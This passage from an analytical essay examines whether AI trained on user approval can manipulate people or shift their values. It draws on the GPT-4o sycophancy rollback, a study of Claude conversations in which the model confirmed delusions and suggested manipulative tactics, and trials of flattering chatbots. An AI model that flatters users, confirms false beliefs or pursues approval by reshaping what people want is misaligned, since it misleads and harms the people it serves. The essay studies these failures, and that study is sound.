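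The evidence he sees can have the same effect. He can form his own view of people's lives if he watches raw footage of them, but he depends on those people's view if he reads reports they have written. In the extreme case, the AI predicts only the rating that somebody in the future will give, and he reads it out. Footage of people filling in satisfaction surveys would be no better, because it would also give him only their ratings.

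An honest AI wouldn't necessarily solve this. A person who got the honest answers that *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* aims for could learn that she will eat over the next day and that nobody will shoot her, but she might not learn that someone will talk to her and cleverly lead her to a view she wouldn't really endorse. The paper's methods probably can't be extended to detect that kind of influence, so it proposes to manage without detecting it.

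Part of the proposal, as in the delegation chain, is to have an outsider judge each future. The man who hasn't seen the advertisement would judge the life of the man who has, so the AI gains nothing by making people easy to please. This removes the most direct reward for manipulation, but the outsider still has to understand the future he is judging, and he may want different things from everyone who would live in it. A woman who has never had children isn't obviously a better judge of motherhood than a mother is. The outsider also avoids only the influences that differ between the futures, so if the same AI has talked to people in all of them, every available judge has heard from it.

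The other part is to compare many futures. Suppose the man doesn't care beforehand which of a thousand advertisements he sees, and the AI predicts that 999 of them would leave him thinking that a life of making paperclips is a waste, while one would leave him longing for it. Since he had no preference among these futures, the AI should go by what he would conclude in most of them. Nobody has to know how the one advertisement works, or even that it is manipulative. The method relies on manipulation being rare unless somebody has searched for it.

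But good influences can also be rare. Perhaps only one of the thousand teachers a girl might have had would have led her to love mathematics, and the same averaging would count her love of it as an aberration. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* imagines that people might slowly lose their minds in most atmospheres other than the one they evolved to breathe. Averaging over possible atmospheres would then make madness the correct result of reflection. The report proposes giving extra weight to conditions like those in which people have always lived. This solves the problem for atmospheres but helps less with chatbot conversations, because people have never lived with anything much like them.

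### Users who liked the flattery

Developers have already had trouble with training AI on users' approval. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model was flattering people. It also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree.

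Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the users' approval against the testers' unease. It sided with the users, which it now considers a mistake. The testers were a little like the outside judge, because their job was to compare the model with the company's written principles rather than to say whether they liked using it.

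*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with flattery that people see through after a week. It wouldn't help if the flattery changed what satisfies them, because their later ratings would reflect that change. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, as calling any use of thumbs-up data risky because he doubts that anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong.

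An AI system can earn approval it doesn't deserve without changing what people value. There is no sign that the update changed users' values. Those who tried it seem to have liked it fairly quickly, so it probably appealed to a taste for agreement that they already had.

### Ratings and regret in real conversations

A much larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked for signs that chatbots do alter people. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. AI models classified and summarised the conversations to protect privacy. The researchers call a person *disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because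 a transcript rarely shows what somebody values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and fewer than 1% of those about software. These figures are approximate. The classifier's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test because there were only four levels.

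To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. But if people had noticed and disliked what was happening, the ratings should have been lower.

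The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred. In about one conversation in 2,100, people seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret. In about one in 5,600, people seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted. Many regretted it at once, and some said "it wasn't me". Among the rated conversations, those in which people adopted false beliefs scored above average, while those in which people acted against their values scored well below it.

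That contrast comes partly from the method. The classifier recognised actions against a person's values largely by her regret, and someone who has just said she regrets following the advice is unlikely to click thumbs-up. But the result about false beliefs is worrying for anyone who trains on hindsight feedback, because these people had already acted on the advice and still approved of it. Waiting longer might not have helped, because they needed someone to tell them the facts.

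The researchers found nobody in the 1.5 million conversations whose value judgments Claude had demonstrably distorted, but they warn against taking much comfort from this. Their method could detect such a case only if the person noticed the distortion and said so in the same conversation, and a person whose values had changed completely would see no reason to complain.

Developers often train chatbots against a *preference model*, which predicts the answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 artificial prompts chosen to draw out disempowering replies, they used it to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers. The share of disempowering answers stayed about the same. So this preference model did little to discourage such answers, though it did not strongly reward them, as the raw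 thumbs-up data might have.

### Three weeks with a flattering AI

A randomized trial can show what a person would have thought if she had used a different AI, which transcripts can't. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. All three AIs were GPT-4o with different instructions. Over three weeks, participants had twelve conversations about personal matters on which the researchers thought agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

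People who talked to the flattering AI found their conversations more helpful than people who talked to the neutral one did. They felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow the advice. They also felt better understood, and this feeling grew over the three weeks, although the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

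The effects outside the conversations were smaller. On a seven-point scale comparing the AI with friends and family as a source of advice, people with the flattering AI ended up 0.37 points closer to treating them as equals. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with other people. The researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory. The trial found no effect on people's intellectual humility or on how favourably they compared themselves with the average person, and they were no more certain of their opinions than the neutral group.

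The flattering AI clearly raised approval, and it may have slightly lowered people's satisfaction with the alternatives. The second effect matters to anyone comparing a chatbot with a friend, because the chatbot can get the better rating by making friends seem less understanding. But the trial didn't ask people what they value in life, and three weeks may be too short for their values to change.

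A trial like this could test directly whether an AI produces its own approval. Each group would rate its own three weeks and also read a full account of somebody else's in the other group. The results might look like this (the scores are invented):

| Who judges | Three weeks with the flattering AI | Three weeks with the neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who used the flattering AI | 8 | 4 |
| People who used the neutral AI | 5 | 6 |

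If each group rated only its own experience, the flattering AI would score higher, 8 to 6. But people who hadn't used it would prefer the neutral one, 6 to 5. A developer who saw the whole table would know that the flattering AI's lead depended on who was judging. She still wouldn't know which group was right, since people who used the flattering AI might have learned something that a description of it can't convey.

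### Preferences that move after a conversation

Some of the best evidence that conversations with an AI change what people later want concerns whom they confide in. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to text with one or the other for five minutes. The AI was rated more highly than the stranger only among people who had wanted an AI, even though an automated check found its replies equally empathetic whichever partner people had preferred.

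Of the people who talked to an AI, about 68% had wanted one beforehand, and 70.1% said afterwards that they would choose one next time, a gain of roughly two points for the AI. Of those who talked to a human stranger, about 62% had wanted an AI beforehand, but only 45.5% would choose one next time, a gain of nearly seventeen points for the strangers. This suggests that the strangers changed more minds than the AI did, although nobody would accuse them of manipulation. Comparing only the answers given afterwards would make the AI's effect look much larger than it seems to have been. The questions before and after differed a little, however, and people who had wanted a human did become more open to AI after talking to an AI.

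The same paper reports a longer experiment, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Before and after the experiment, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and whether they would choose to talk to a human about them. They could say yes to both.

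| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The content of the conversations probably caused the shift towards AI, because the fall in choosing a human was statistically clear only in the personal group, not in the impersonal group. People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were also more likely to choose an AI at the end, but they may have shared their feelings with it more often.

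This change in preference is not obviously a change in values. In the shorter experiments, people found the AI more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. Someone who discovers this and confides in it more often may still want what she wanted before, a sympathetic listener. The researchers also recorded only what people said they would do, and didn't check whether they actually confided less in their friends.

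### Choosing influences in advance

With Christiano's list of approved influences, people would not have to recognise manipulation when they meet it. A woman might list her friends, her newspaper and a chatbot for help with spreadsheets.

The month-long experiment found an effect that such a list could leave out. Among people who could talk about anything, fewer than 10% of conversations were mainly about emotional support, yet their willingness to confide in an AI rose almost as much as it did in the personal group. Someone who had approved a chatbot for everyday use would probably not have thought to approve or refuse this change. People may also approve influence they should be wary of, as most of those who tried the three styles of AI did.

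Approving only other people wouldn't avoid the difficulty. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which Claude wrote romantic messages word for word, told the user how many hours to wait before sending them, and suggested manipulative tactics. A woman who received such messages may well have put the boyfriend who sent them on her list of approved people. Even without AI, advertisers, preachers and friends compete to persuade people. Christiano concedes that this makes it hard to say which social influences a person wants, a point that Wei Dai often presses.

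*Wei Dai's Shortform* suggests that defending people against manipulation by AI may require solving *metaphilosophy*, the problem of what makes philosophical reasoning good, and that this could take decades. Curbing flattery seems to require less, since OpenAI's testers partly noticed it just by using the model. The requirement is more plausible for an AI that discusses with people what they should care about. A good argument and a manipulative one can both leave a person with new values and a sincere belief that she was right to change them. To tell the two apart, the AI would need an account of good argument that doesn't depend on her being convinced.

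### Looking one day ahead

Short steps help with the problem of strange futures, because a person in a delegation chain can usually understand what tomorrow will be like without asking the people in it how happy they are. For example, if watching an advertisement would make her want to spend the next morning bending wire, she will refuse to watch it.

The real shifts were much slower than that. In the personal group, willingness to confide in an AI rose by 11.6 percentage points over 28 days, an average of about one more person in 240 each day. Almost everyone who looked a day ahead would have seen herself, after a pleasant chat, making the same choice as today. The man in the paperclip example would also see little change a day ahead if his enthusiasm took five years to develop.

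Christiano's reply that ordinary life carries the same risk is less reassuring here. The people and events that shape someone's life mostly push in different directions, and nobody has trained them on that person's approval. A chatbot with millions of users may push them all in the same direction every day.

Taking a longer view could catch a slow drift, but it might also block changes that Charlie needed. One such check would be easy with the figures from the month-long experiment. Before a new user began talking to a chatbot about her private life, its developer could tell her that, after a month of such conversations, the share of people who would choose a human for them fell from about 83% to 72%, and ask whether she would mind if that happened to her. It would be hard to call the shift manipulation if she said she wouldn't mind, but if she said she would, her contentment a month later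 would be poor evidence that the chatbot had served her well.
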